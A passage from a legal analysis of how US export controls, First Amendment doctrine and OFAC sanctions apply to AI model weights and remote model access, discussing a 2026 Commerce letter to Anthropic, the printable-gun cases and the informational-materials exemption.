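Most of the legal argument about the letter concerned what, if anything, Anthropic was exporting, since the weights stay on its servers when a customer abroad uses a model. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits weights better than any other part of a model because they are the actual technology. But a control on weights alone would have applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including some of the people needed to fix the flaw, rather than to ordinary customers.

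BIS's record mostly weighs against treating remote use as an export. Its three advisory opinions on cloud software were still on its website in June 2026. Harvard Law Review notes that BIS explained in a 2016 rule that neither "merely seeing an item briefly" nor potential access to technology is necessarily a release. The AI Diffusion Rule imposed no new restriction on using models through applications or programming interfaces, and BIS recommended this kind of access so that people abroad could benefit from powerful models while the weights stayed secure. Seventeen months later, Commerce demanded a licence for such access.

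In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of items subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about whether an agency already has a power.

The government had two possible replies. One was the distillation argument, which the Harvard Law Review answered with its comparison to object code. The other starts from the EAR's definition of "technology", which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack that depends on controlled software, could meet this definition. Sending such an answer abroad would then be an export in the ordinary sense.

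This second theory is more promising, but it fits the June letter badly. Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build or use. Most answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks. As Rozenshtein points out, a ban on all foreign use would make sense only as a precaution, assuming that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could do so.

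#### What authority did Commerce have?

One of the two provisions Lutnick cited, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Cremean reads section 4817(b) as allowing US agencies to extend their export jurisdiction into foreign countries, so a worldwide control is consistent with it. However, the four House members read another part of the section as requiring interagency consultation and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology, and they asked whether Commerce had followed that process.

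Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a partial answer at a congressional hearing in July. He said that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, because is-informed letters do not need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). This defence works better for the letter's other legal basis, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS send such letters about items that might reach foreign military intelligence. But that section covers only particular countries, so it is hard to see how it could justify a licence requirement for a Canadian programmer.

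Commerce therefore needed both provisions. Section 4817 could support a worldwide control but seems to require a process that Commerce skipped. Commerce could send a private letter under Section 744.22(b), but that section did not clearly allow the letter to apply worldwide. A court might have let Commerce combine the two, though there is no known precedent. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce normally uses is-informed letters to stop sales to specific customers, often sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

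Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not cooperate voluntarily before release. He did not suggest that Commerce would avoid such letters in future.

### Which open weights count as "published"?

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one form of insurance against another sudden shutdown. This protects anyone who already has the files, because a letter to the developer cannot disable a copy in Toronto. Future downloads depend on whether the weights are published.

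Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic itself might have relied on the publication exclusion because its models were widely used. That argument seems unlikely to work, since the exclusion covers software and technology that the public can obtain, and Anthropic's customers could obtain only the models' outputs, not their weights.

Open weights fit the exclusion for published software and technology much better. The exclusion covers both categories, so it can apply even if lawyers disagree about which one weights belong to. Whether a particular model's weights count as published depends on the terms of release.

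#### An ungated download

Suppose a laboratory in California posts a model's weights on a public website. Anyone can download them without an account, and the licence lets users copy, change and redistribute them. These weights are published, so the EAR do not apply to the files, whatever the model's size. A company on the Entity List can download them like anyone else.

BIS also could not use an is-informed letter under section 744.22(b) to restrict those downloads, because that section covers only items subject to the EAR. BIS would first have to change the exclusion or find another legal basis.

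#### A download behind identity checks

Some developers require users to fill out a form before downloading the weights. If the site asks for a name and e-mail address and then gives everyone access, it works much like a free subscription. Under Section 734.7, information can be published through a subscription open to any individual who wants one, so these weights are probably published too.

The public cannot get the weights if an employee reviews each request and may refuse it, even if the developer approves a thousand researchers. Each approval of someone abroad looks like an ordinary export of unpublished technology, even if the developer describes the model as open. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS defined a closed-weight model as one whose weights "are not published", leaving no category between open and closed.

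Excluding particular nationalities to comply with sanctions may bring a model under export controls. A developer might block users in Iran to be safe under OFAC's sanctions, but the download is then no longer open to "any individual", and BIS could argue that the weights are therefore unpublished. Section 734.7 does not specify how many people a developer can exclude before a download stops being public. Blocking one embargoed country probably matters less than admitting only citizens of a few friendly ones.

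The problem may also be temporary. If the licence permits redistribution, the first approved user can post a copy that anyone can download. It would then be strange to treat the same files as unpublished when they come from the developer's own site. Any transfers the developer made before the copy appeared would still have been exports of unpublished weights.

#### Weights under a restrictive licence

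Licences can restrict what people do with a model or whom they share it with. A ban on military use, or on commercial use by very large companies, leaves users free to pass the files on. Section 734.7 concerns restrictions on dissemination, so weights under such a licence probably count as published.

Many licences also require anyone who shares the model to pass on the same terms. This requirement is probably as harmless as similar conditions in ordinary open-source licences.

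A licence that forbids redistribution is much riskier. The developer might argue that everyone can get the weights from the original site, so the ban keeps them from nobody. It could add that copyright does not stop a subscription journal from counting as published. But copyright applies to almost everything people publish, whereas the developer chose to add a restriction of exactly the kind the definition mentions. The argument against the developer seems stronger, but neither the text of section 734.7 nor the AI Diffusion Rule settles the matter.

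A clause that forbids sharing the weights with people in a named country raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A clause that only requires users to obey export law probably changes nothing, because they already have to.

For most developers, failing the publication test would currently have modest consequences, because weights subject to the EAR do not automatically need a licence. While Commerce leaves 4E091 unenforced, most general-purpose weights can probably be exported to most countries as EAR99 items. Restrictions would still apply to embargoed countries, certain organisations on the Entity List, and military or weapons uses. If Commerce began to enforce 4E091 again, the developer of a gated model above the threshold could need a licence for nearly every approved user outside the favoured destinations, while an ungated model of the same size would not need one.

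### Weights shared before release

Developers often have good reasons to share weights privately before a launch. A foreign university may want to test the model's safety, or a volunteer who maintains software for running models may need time to add support for a new design. Weights shared this way are still unpublished, even if the launch is close.

If an American laboratory sends model weights to a volunteer in Shenzhen a week before releasing them publicly, it is exporting them to China. If the weights are EAR99 and she works on her own, the laboratory probably doesn't need a licence. It does need one if she is receiving them for an employer whose Entity List entry covers all items subject to the EAR. If the model is large enough to fall under 4E091, the law formally requires a licence, which BIS would presume to refuse, although Commerce has said it will not enforce that requirement.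 In all three cases, she could download the same files from a public site a week later without a licence.

The publication exclusion covers submissions to co-authors and reviewers before publication, so a laboratory that sent the weights to a foreign co-author of the paper describing the model could reasonably rely on it. The argument would be weaker if the recipient were a hosting company that wanted to prepare a commercial service.

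Developers can also share weights through a private online repository. BIS's 2016 explanation implies that giving a foreign collaborator permission to open the repository is not yet a release, because potential access is not enough. Once someone in another country downloads the weights, the developer has sent them abroad.

Foreign employees in the United States are a harder case, because the definition of a deemed export covers technology and source code but not object code. Weights resemble object code in that a computer can run them but a person cannot usefully read them. If the law treated them as object code, a laboratory could give them to a Chinese engineer in its California office without making a deemed export. But BIS classified weights as technology in 4E091, and Harvard Law Review agrees that access to them is probably a release of technology. The AI Diffusion Rule waived the resulting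 licence requirement for employees of companies based in the United States or the favoured destinations, but the June 2026 letter to Anthropic did not.

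## Could the US government require a licence to publish model weights?

The government might be able to require a licence, but no American court has ruled on whether the First Amendment protects model weights. BIS could try to remove open weights from the publication exclusion, or Congress could pass a law requiring developers to get permission before posting them. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

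An export licence requirement would also affect Americans, because a developer can't easily limit a public file to the United States. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests that AI licensing could borrow from existing systems, such as the approval of aircraft designs and new medicines. But a developer publishing weights may have a free-speech claim that an aircraft maker doesn't have.

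### Are weights speech?

Developers publish weights partly so that other people can learn from them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, examine weights to find out how a model stores a fact or why it refuses a request, which they can't do through a chat window. Other researchers alter the weights and publish the result for others to study. *Junger* protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and AI researchers can make much the same argument about weights, which, like musical scores, can convey ideas even though few people can read them.

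Some writers go further. An essay in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to be "pure speech" themselves. Restrictions on them would then face strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that it has a compelling reason and has chosen the least restrictive means. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) bases its case partly on a right to information and a right to editorial control. For an open model, the editorial argument would be that the weights embody its developer's choices about what text to train it on and what kinds of answer to train it to give.

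The case against First Amendment protection starts from the fact that nobody writes weights. A training program adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output improves, and a person who opens the file can't read an argument in it. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, contrasts source code, which people use to express ideas to each other, with weights, which work mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* concludes that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. A developer denied a licence for the weights could still publish a paper explaining how the model works.

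The model's answers may add little to the developer's First Amendment claim either. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out that when ChatGPT names a favourite Beatle, the user and everyone at OpenAI might disagree with the choice, so it is hard to call the answer a message from one human to another. The essay still accepts that weights may have some First Amendment protection. The legal scholar Peter Salib also denies that AI outputs are protected speech, but notes that the First Amendment applies, less strictly, to rules on tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers.

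The case against protection seems stronger when a company downloads a model to answer customers' e-mails than when a researcher downloads the same model to study how it works. A licence requirement would stop both from getting it.

### Banning content and regulating function

Courts have faced a similar question about ordinary software. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, film studios sued Eric Corley under a federal statute that banned distributing tools for getting around copy protection. His hacker magazine had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks the encryption on DVDs. In 2001, the Second Circuit agreed that computer code can be speech but upheld an order against posting the program.

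A law that restricts material because of the ideas or information in it regulates content, and usually faces strict scrutiny. The court found that the DVD law instead applied to DeCSS because of what the program made a computer do. It therefore used intermediate scrutiny, much the same test that judges had chosen for encryption code in Karn's and Junger's cases. Corley could still criticise the studios' encryption or explain in general terms how it worked.

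Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a case about printable guns, explains that *Corley* also distinguished between audiences. Under *Corley*, the First Amendment never protects a programmer's instructions to a computer, and it sometimes protects what a program communicates to an ordinary user. The Second Circuit presumed that the First Amendment applied when one programmer communicated with another through code, even object code. This helps open-weight developers, because a file can be speech even if it is written in a form meant for machines.

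A licence requirement based on what a model can do to a computer system would be easier to defend than one based on what it can explain. A requirement for models that can break into computer networks would look like a regulation of function, while a ban on models that criticise the government would plainly regulate content. A model that can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen is a harder case because its function is to produce sentences, whereas DeCSS produced an unlocked film. The government would say it was regulating a dangerous capability, and the developer would reply that the capability consists of giving people information.

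### The printable-gun cases

The closest modern test case involves Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns. In 2013 the State Department told it to take down its files, including those for a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator, under the same weapons controls that had once covered encryption. The company sued. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit voted two to one to leave the controls in place while the case continued. The majority reasoned that a delay would harm the company only temporarily, whereas files released on the internet would never go away. It did not decide whether the company was likely to win its First Amendment claim.

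The federal government settled in 2018, but the dispute continued, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* recounts. That July, New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed, and in November the state made it a crime to give unlicensed people in New Jersey digital instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. (The federal exception in section 734.7(c) concerns similar files.) The company and a gun-rights group challenged the state's actions, and the parties spent years disputing whether Texas or New Jersey judges should hear the case.

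On February 12, 2026, a three-judge panel of the Third Circuit ruled for New Jersey. Krause wrote that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but that judges cannot assume it does, because code is "inherently functional". Whoever claims protection must show that the law burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas. Courts should consider the code's technical nature and purpose, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what, if anything, the code communicates.

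Krause rejected *Junger*'s comparison with a musical score. She reasoned that performing music is always expressive, whereas some code only performs a task. She borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who had observed that robbing a bank is a very effective way to teach someone how to do it, yet nobody has a First Amendment right to rob a bank. She also cited rulings in which courts treated navigational charts more like a compass than a book, even though charts convey information.

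The court never decided whether the gun files were speech. The company's complaint listed file types without explaining which ones the law restricted or what ideas they conveyed. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add these details, but the company declined. The appeal judges therefore upheld the dismissal without considering whether the law was a prior restraint.

Commentators have read the decision in opposite ways. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), by a group that litigates for gun control, treats it as a clear victory for regulation, which goes somewhat further than the court did. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that the decision improved technology companies' chances of getting First Amendment protection for their code,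 if they can convince judges that the code is expressive.

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case on April 10 (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). The company then asked the Supreme Court to take it. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, its lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), argue that the appeal courts now disagree about when a judge should consider what code does. Under *Junger*, the judge first applies the First Amendment, then considers the code's function when weighing the government's reasons. In the Third Circuit, function can keep the First Amendment from applying at all. Blackman and Flores add that a federal judge in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's test within about two weeks.

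According to the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), the justices asked New Jersey for a response in September, and the state filed its opposition on November 25. At the start of December, the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case. If it does, it could settle only the dispute between Texas and New Jersey, which is the first question in the petition.

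#### How the test would apply to weights

Defense Distributed argued that its files "do not self-execute" and merely store information. An AI developer could make the same argument, because a weights file also does nothing until someone loads it into other software. That argument alone would probably not satisfy the Third Circuit's test.

The developer would do better to supply the details that Defense Distributed left out. It could point to researchers who had downloaded earlier models, describe what they learned from the weights, and show that they could not have learned it from a paper or a hosted service. The government would reply that most people download weights to run them. Krause's test concerns the particular use that a law burdens, so a court might protect the developer's right to share weights with researchers but not a right to post them for everyone.

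The result could also depend on where the developer sued. In Ohio, a judge might extend *Junger* from source code to weights and go straight to the government's reasons for the licence. In Pennsylvania, the developer would first have to show that the weights were expressive. Many of the largest American AI companies are in California, where they lost a favourable precedent when the Ninth Circuit withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion.

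### Permission before publication

Even if weights are speech and the government may restrict some of them, a licensing system could be unconstitutional. *Corley* concerned an order that a judge issued after a trial. Under a licensing system, an official can stop publication before any judge has considered the matter, and courts are much more suspicious of that.

The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film without submitting it, and the state prosecuted him even though it conceded that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the system gave too little protection against wrongful censorship. It required the safeguards that the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion later found missing from the encryption rules: a quick decision, prompt court review,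 and a requirement that the censor go to court and prove its case. Any restraint before the court rules may last only long enough to preserve the existing situation.

These safeguards don't apply to every permit. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city requiring permits for large gatherings in parks did not have to go to court each time it refused one, because the rule had nothing to do with what people said. The city still needed clear standards and had to let applicants challenge a refusal. If a court decided that a licence for weights regulated only their function, the government might have to meet only this easier test.

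Meeting either test would be difficult under existing export law. ECRA exempts BIS from the general statute under which people challenge federal agencies in court, although a developer could still bring a constitutional claim. If BIS extended the 4E091 control to published weights and kept its presumption of denial, applicants would have to justify publication, even though *Freedman* places the burden of justifying suppression on the government. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic imposed its restriction first and gave little explanation, an approach that would have been hard to defend if the letter had concerned published speech.

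The standards also have to be public, because a developer can't easily show that officials have misapplied a rule it hasn't seen. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's current AI framework as a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration had not released it. As of October, outsiders did not know which models it covered.

#### Vagle's proposal

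Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any regime for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. This is a sensible precaution. The protections would give the regime a better chance of surviving if a court later decided that weights were speech, and the government would have lost only some speed and discretion if the court decided otherwise.

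A system that met all of *Freedman*'s requirements might give an agency 30 days to test any model above a published threshold of dangerous capability. If the agency did nothing, the developer could release the weights. To stop the release, the agency would have to sue, prove that the model crossed the threshold and get a quick ruling.

Free-speech advocates could object that fair procedure doesn't make a restriction lawful. The censors in *Freedman* were looking for obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect, but it usually does protect information about viruses or computer security. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. A small group of volunteers might also abandon a release rather than pay for testing and lawyers, even if it would have won.

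People worried about dangerous models would object to the deadline and the burden of proof. Someone persuaded by Rozenshtein might ask why the government should accept either if weights are mainly machine instructions. A judge can watch a film in an afternoon, but testers may need months to find out what a model can do, and some of the evidence may be classified. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the weights and no later ruling could recall them, the kind of permanent harm that concerned the Fifth Circuit in 2016. Congress could allow more time for testing, but a delay of many months would be hard to reconcile with the brief restraint that *Freedman* permits.

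## Does sanctions law exempt code and models that are already public?

Sanctions law has no general exemption for published items, but it does exempt "information or informational materials", which probably covers finished open-source code and may cover model weights. The exemption doesn't extend to creating or improving something for a sanctioned person, so it protects an open project's released files better than the collaboration that produces them.

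The EAR's exclusion for published material does not apply to sanctions, because OFAC restricts dealings with people and places whether or not the item involved is public. OFAC's *Guidance on Informational Materials*, an early ruling about Iran, describes a ban on exporting any goods, technology or services to the country. If an American consultant downloads a public model and installs it for a bank in Tehran, the files may be outside the EAR, but she has still provided the bank with a service.

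### The Berman Amendment

Before 1988 the government applied embargoes to printed matter as well as other goods. Officials seized shipments of magazines and books from embargoed countries. Under one Treasury rule, Americans could import Cuban publications but had to pay for them into blocked American accounts that the sellers couldn't use. Courts generally accepted such measures because any harm to speech was incidental to a trade policy.

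Congress responded in 1988 with the Berman Amendment, which took away the President's power under IEEPA to restrict, "directly or indirectly", trade in publications, films and "other informational materials". Congress widened the exemption in 1994. Under 50 U.S.C. § 1702(b)(3), it now protects the import or export of "any information or informational materials", commercial or not, whatever form they take and however people send them. The statute's examples include photographs, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds but not software, though the list is expressly incomplete.

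*H.R. Conf. Rep. 103-482* (1994), the congressional report that accompanied the change, discusses it under the heading "Free Trade in Ideas" and explains that no embargo may restrict information "that is protected under the First Amendment". This wording could hurt AI developers, since no court has decided whether the First Amendment protects model weights. However, the report also describes the exemption as applying to any type of information, and the statute doesn't mention the First Amendment. A developer could reasonably argue that a file of numbers is "information" even if it is not speech.

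The exemption does not cover exports "otherwise controlled" under two sections of an older export law. For one of those sections, this exclusion applies only to the extent that the controls served non-proliferation or counter-terrorism policy. Congress repealed both sections in 2018, when it passed ECRA, but left the references to them in IEEPA. According to TURBOFAC, a research database for sanctions lawyers, the repeal may indirectly affect the exemption's scope. It probably makes no practical difference for weights that are outside the EAR anyway.

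### How OFAC narrowed the exemption

OFAC's regulations repeat the exemption and then limit it. The Iran rule, which FindLaw reproduces as of January 2025, excludes materials "not fully created and in existence" at the date of the transaction. It also excludes "substantive or artistic alteration or enhancement", marketing and business consulting. An American may therefore buy a finished book from an Iranian author but needs a licence to pay an advance for the next one. Subscriptions to widely circulated magazines are still exempt, even though later issues don't exist yet when the reader pays.

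The same limits appear in OFAC's programmes against listed persons. TURBOFAC's *31 CFR 595.206* comments that the exemption has the same scope across programmes.

The rule also doesn't cover transactions connected with exporting software that is subject to the EAR. Published code is generally outside the EAR, so this limit doesn't apply to it. An older OFAC definition, which TURBOFAC's *31 CFR 536.306* discusses, excludes certain software that is not publicly available. This implies that public software can qualify, though OFAC has never stated this as a general rule.

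The Justice Department defines the same phrase more narrowly in its rules on transfers of sensitive data to certain countries. Its definition, in the eCFR's *Information or informational materials*, covers only "expressive material" and excludes data that is "technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive". Weights would probably fall outside this definition. It doesn't bind OFAC, but it suggests how the government might argue in a court case about weights.

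#### A chemist's database

The main appeal ruling on OFAC's limits concerns software. Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer with American and Iranian citizenship, sold Iranian buyers ChemPlan, a program containing prices and scientific information that chemical companies could use to estimate costs and judge which products were worth making. He also agreed to provide technology for building chemical plants in Iran. Prosecutors charged him with violating the embargo, and he argued that ChemPlan was informational material. According to Quimbee's *U.S. v. Amirnazmi*, the jury found that the program had not been fully created when he sold it. He was sentenced to four years in prison for this and other offences, including bank fraud (vLex, *U.S. v. Amirnazmi*).

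In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the convictions and accepted OFAC's "fully created" rule as a permissible reading of the statute. The court interpreted the rule to mean that OFAC may not restrict the sale of widely circulated, standard products ("prefabricated or mass-produced informational materials") but may restrict material made to a particular customer's specifications.

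An open-weight model that anyone can download looks like a mass-produced work under this test, but a version adapted for one customer does not. The ruling may be less secure than it was in 2011, because the court deferred to OFAC's interpretation. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves, though it did not overturn earlier decisions that relied on deference.

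### Is editing a forbidden service?

The most public dispute over these limits concerned scientific papers. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American professional society, had restricted services to its members in Iran and stopped editing papers by authors there, and it asked OFAC what it was allowed to do. In September 2003 OFAC replied that IEEE could publish an Iranian author's paper but needed a licence for much of the usual editing. Even correcting grammar or reordering sentences might count as a forbidden enhancement of the manuscript.

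Publishers and scientists objected that this made the exemption nearly useless, because journals rarely print a paper exactly as submitted. After IEEE explained its process in more detail, OFAC told it in April 2004 that its peer review and copy editing were exempt after all, because they did not amount to co-writing the paper with the author. TURBOFAC's *Examples of Transactions Exempt as Incident to Underlying Informational Materials Transactions* still lists some kinds of peer review and copy editing as exempt.

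The April letter left book publishers uncertain because an editor may help an author rewrite whole chapters. Groups representing publishers and writers sued that September, and the Iranian lawyer and Nobel Peace laureate Shirin Ebadi sued separately over her plans to publish a memoir in the United States. In December 2004 OFAC issued general licences for publishing with people in Cuba, Iran and Sudan. They allowed Americans to commission new works, edit them substantially and collaborate with authors, though not with the governments of those countries. Mondaq's *The Information Divide* describes this as an expansion of the Berman Amendment, covering manuscripts, books, journals and newspapers on paper or online.

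OFAC licensed activities that it still considered forbidden without permission, which left the exemption itself unchanged. It can quickly withdraw or suspend a licence, as it did in August 2026 when it suspended the Iranian licences for academic exchanges and conference services.

When open-source maintainers review a contribution, they do much the same work as the IEEE editors. But the publishing licences cover written publications and expressly exclude services for developing, producing or designing software. A maintainer can argue that code review is exempt because it is like peer review, but can't rely on the licences if OFAC disagrees.

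### TikTok and WeChat

In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against two Chinese-owned apps, the video platform TikTok and the messaging service WeChat. Under his orders the Commerce Department, rather than OFAC, drew up lists of forbidden transactions. The lists barred app stores from distributing the apps and, from a later date, American companies from hosting TikTok's data or carrying its traffic. The government argued that it was regulating business deals, not what users said to each other.

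WeChat users won the first injunction, on September 19, 2020. In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump*, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on the First Amendment, because many Chinese speakers in the United States had no practical substitute for the app. The users had also cited IEEPA, but only its separate protection for a personal communication "which does not involve a transfer of anything of value", and Beeler could not conclude that this claim was likely to succeed. Her ruling therefore doesn't interpret the informational materials exemption.

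Two federal judges interpreted the exemption for informational materials in challenges to the TikTok restrictions. On September 27, 2020, Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the app-store ban in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020). He found that users' videos, photographs and art were informational materials and that the ban at least indirectly regulated their exchange. On October 30, Judge Wendy Beetlestone of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania blocked the whole set of restrictions in *Marland v. Trump* (2020), a suit by three people who earned money from their videos. In December, Nichols also blocked the restrictions that his first order had not covered.

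The two judges disagreed about what "indirectly" means. Beetlestone looked at the effect of the restrictions, whatever the government had intended. She reasoned that they regulated the material on TikTok because they would stop more than 100 million Americans from exchanging it there. She accepted that some effects would be too "tangential" to count.

In his December opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Nichols decided that the test was the government's purpose. He thought the government might be able to close a newspaper for smuggling drugs with its deliveries, because the aim would not be to control the news. But it could not close the paper to keep out foreign propaganda, even by forbidding banks and ink suppliers to deal with it. The TikTok restrictions failed this test because officials had said they wanted to stop Chinese propaganda and keep Americans' data, including images and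 video, from reaching China.

Nichols also thought OFAC had gone too far in its regulation by suggesting that all controls on marketing services were lawful, whatever their aim, though he thought many probably were. The Third Circuit had been more willing to accept the regulation in Amirnazmi's case.

Beetlestone's test is more useful to an open-weight developer than Nichols's. Sanctions on an AI laboratory for supplying an army might also cut off access to its public models. Under Beetlestone's test, the laboratory could point to everyone who had lost access. Under Nichols's, the government could answer that it was targeting military supplies rather than information. That would be harder to argue if officials had announced that they wanted to keep Americans from using the laboratory's models.

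These rulings are modest precedents. All were preliminary injunctions, in which a judge estimates who is likely to win. President Biden revoked the underlying orders in June 2021, before any appeals court had decided the question. The government never disputed that users' videos were informational materials, so neither TikTok judge had to decide whether the app's own code qualified too.

#### Protection outside the exemption

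Some help that the exemption doesn't cover may still be protected speech. In 2025 President Trump sanctioned the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court and banned services to him. Two American human rights advocates who had been giving the prosecutor's office evidence and legal advice sued. The government argued that under IEEPA the order "cannot" prohibit sending information, but the ACLU (2025) complained in a brief for the advocates that the government would not clearly concede that their work was exempt.

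In *Smith v. Trump* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine blocked enforcement against the two advocates on First Amendment grounds. The judge reasoned that the executive order was meant to protect Americans and allies from prosecution, yet also forbade help with cases about Myanmar and Afghanistan. She did not decide the IEEPA claim, doubting that it was ready for a court without evidence that the government meant to punish the exchange of information.

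A maintainer who wants to advise a sanctioned programmer could make the same First Amendment argument, particularly if the advice was unrelated to the reason for the sanctions. But improving software may give a sanctioned organisation a working product, whereas giving evidence and legal advice is plainly speech. The ruling also shows that a judge may refuse to say whether an activity is exempt if OFAC hasn't threatened anyone. Without that certainty in advance, a cautious developer will probably give up the activity.

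### Licences for communication tools

OFAC has separately licensed many tools that people use to communicate online. Section 560.540 of its Iran regulations is a general licence for certain services and software connected with personal communications over the internet. Early versions covered services such as e-mail, chat, social networking and blogging. In September 2022, during mass protests in Iran, OFAC issued a broader licence that added videoconferencing and cloud services supporting communication. OFAC first issued a similar licence under its Russia programme, General License 25, in April 2022. Its examples include messaging, document sharing and web hosting.

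These licences can help an open project run a public mailing list or chat channel. They are a weaker basis for supplying AI models, because the service or software has to be connected with exchanging communications. A translation model built into a messaging app might qualify, but a model that reads X-rays would not. The Russian rules also restrict certain "cloud-based services", according to Harvard Law Review. As with the publishing licences, anyone relying on a communications licence has to check its current terms.

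### Applying the exemption to open models

OFAC has issued no clear guidance on open-source projects, as the Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025) points out. The closest guidance is OFAC's 2022 statement that Americans could copy and repost the open-source code of Tornado Cash, a sanctioned cryptocurrency service. For AI models, lawyers therefore have to work from the statute, OFAC's general rules and a few court decisions, and fill the gaps themselves.

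#### Downloading existing weights

Suppose a university in Tehran trains a Persian-language model and posts the weights. An American who downloads them is importing something that already exists, which both section 1702(b)(3) and OFAC's regulation allow if weights count as information. Lawyers infer that they do, but neither text settles it. Harvard Law Review describes Anthropic's Fable 5 and its outputs as "arguably" informational materials. The argument is stronger for a file that people can copy and study than for a service running on a company's servers. Legion LegalTech raised the informational-materials question in a suit that ended without a ruling.

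Accepting the university's copyright licence is probably safe too. The statute covers commercial exchanges, and in *Kalantari v. NITV Inc* (reproduced on OpenJurist), a 2003 case about Iranian films, the Ninth Circuit held that Americans could acquire exclusive rights to existing films despite the embargo. If they can buy a film's copyright, they can presumably accept a free licence to use a model. A contract for support or future versions would be different because it involves services or work that doesn't exist yet.

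A student in Tehran who downloads published American weights is in a similar position. The exemption covers exports as well as imports, and the weights are outside the EAR. But if the developer gates the release by approving each user individually, the weights may count as unpublished and be subject to the EAR. OFAC could then argue that the exemption does not cover them, because of its exclusion for controlled software.

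#### Hosting weights

A platform that keeps a public copy of a finished model has a good argument that it is only helping existing information circulate. TURBOFAC treats duplicating informational materials and listing existing information on a website as exempt, though this is a commentator's reading of OFAC's practice, not a rule about model hosting. The TikTok decisions add some support, because both judges found that a ban on hosting could indirectly regulate the material on a platform.

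Who posted the copy matters. If an unsanctioned volunteer in Canada uploads the Iranian university's weights, the platform doesn't have to deal with the university. But if the university has its own account, the platform may be giving it storage, usage statistics and technical support, which may not be exempt even if the public download is. A private repository is even harder to defend, because the public can't see its contents and they may be unfinished.

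No court has decided how far the exemption protects a sanctioned organisation's account on a code platform. A cautious platform could leave the existing weights online but disable the account's other features. Lawyers infer that the exemption allows this, so an express licence from OFAC would be much safer.

#### Asking a sanctioned author for a fix

If an American user asks the Iranian model's author to fix code that crashes on long documents, the fix doesn't yet exist, so it is not "fully created and in existence". OFAC's text strongly suggests that providing it is prohibited, and *Amirnazmi* supports OFAC's power to restrict work made for a particular recipient. The rule covers free services as well as paid ones.

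If the author had already posted the fix publicly, the user could download it like any other finished code. The Linux Foundation makes the same distinction between existing code and code written on request.

Whether IEEPA allows someone merely to report the crash is less clear. It protects personal messages that transfer nothing of value, and a short description of a fault might qualify. But the report may help the author improve the model, and the author's reply may contain a useful correction. In December 2020 Nichols read "anything of value" to mean what the people communicating give each other, not what the platform gains from carrying their messages. Under that reading, a bug report becomes riskier as it turns into an exchange of technical help. No court has decided where the protection ends for software.

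#### Fine-tuning a model for a sanctioned user

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further to improve it at a particular task. If an American company does this for a sanctioned bank, using the bank's documents, the exemption almost certainly doesn't apply. The tuned version did not exist before the deal, and the company is altering the original weights to suit one customer. OFAC's regulation excludes both the new work and the enhancement from the exemption, and the Third Circuit upheld the agency's distinction between standard and custom-made products. The only inference needed is that fine-tuning counts as a "substantive" alteration, which seems likely because the bank would have little reason to want it otherwise.

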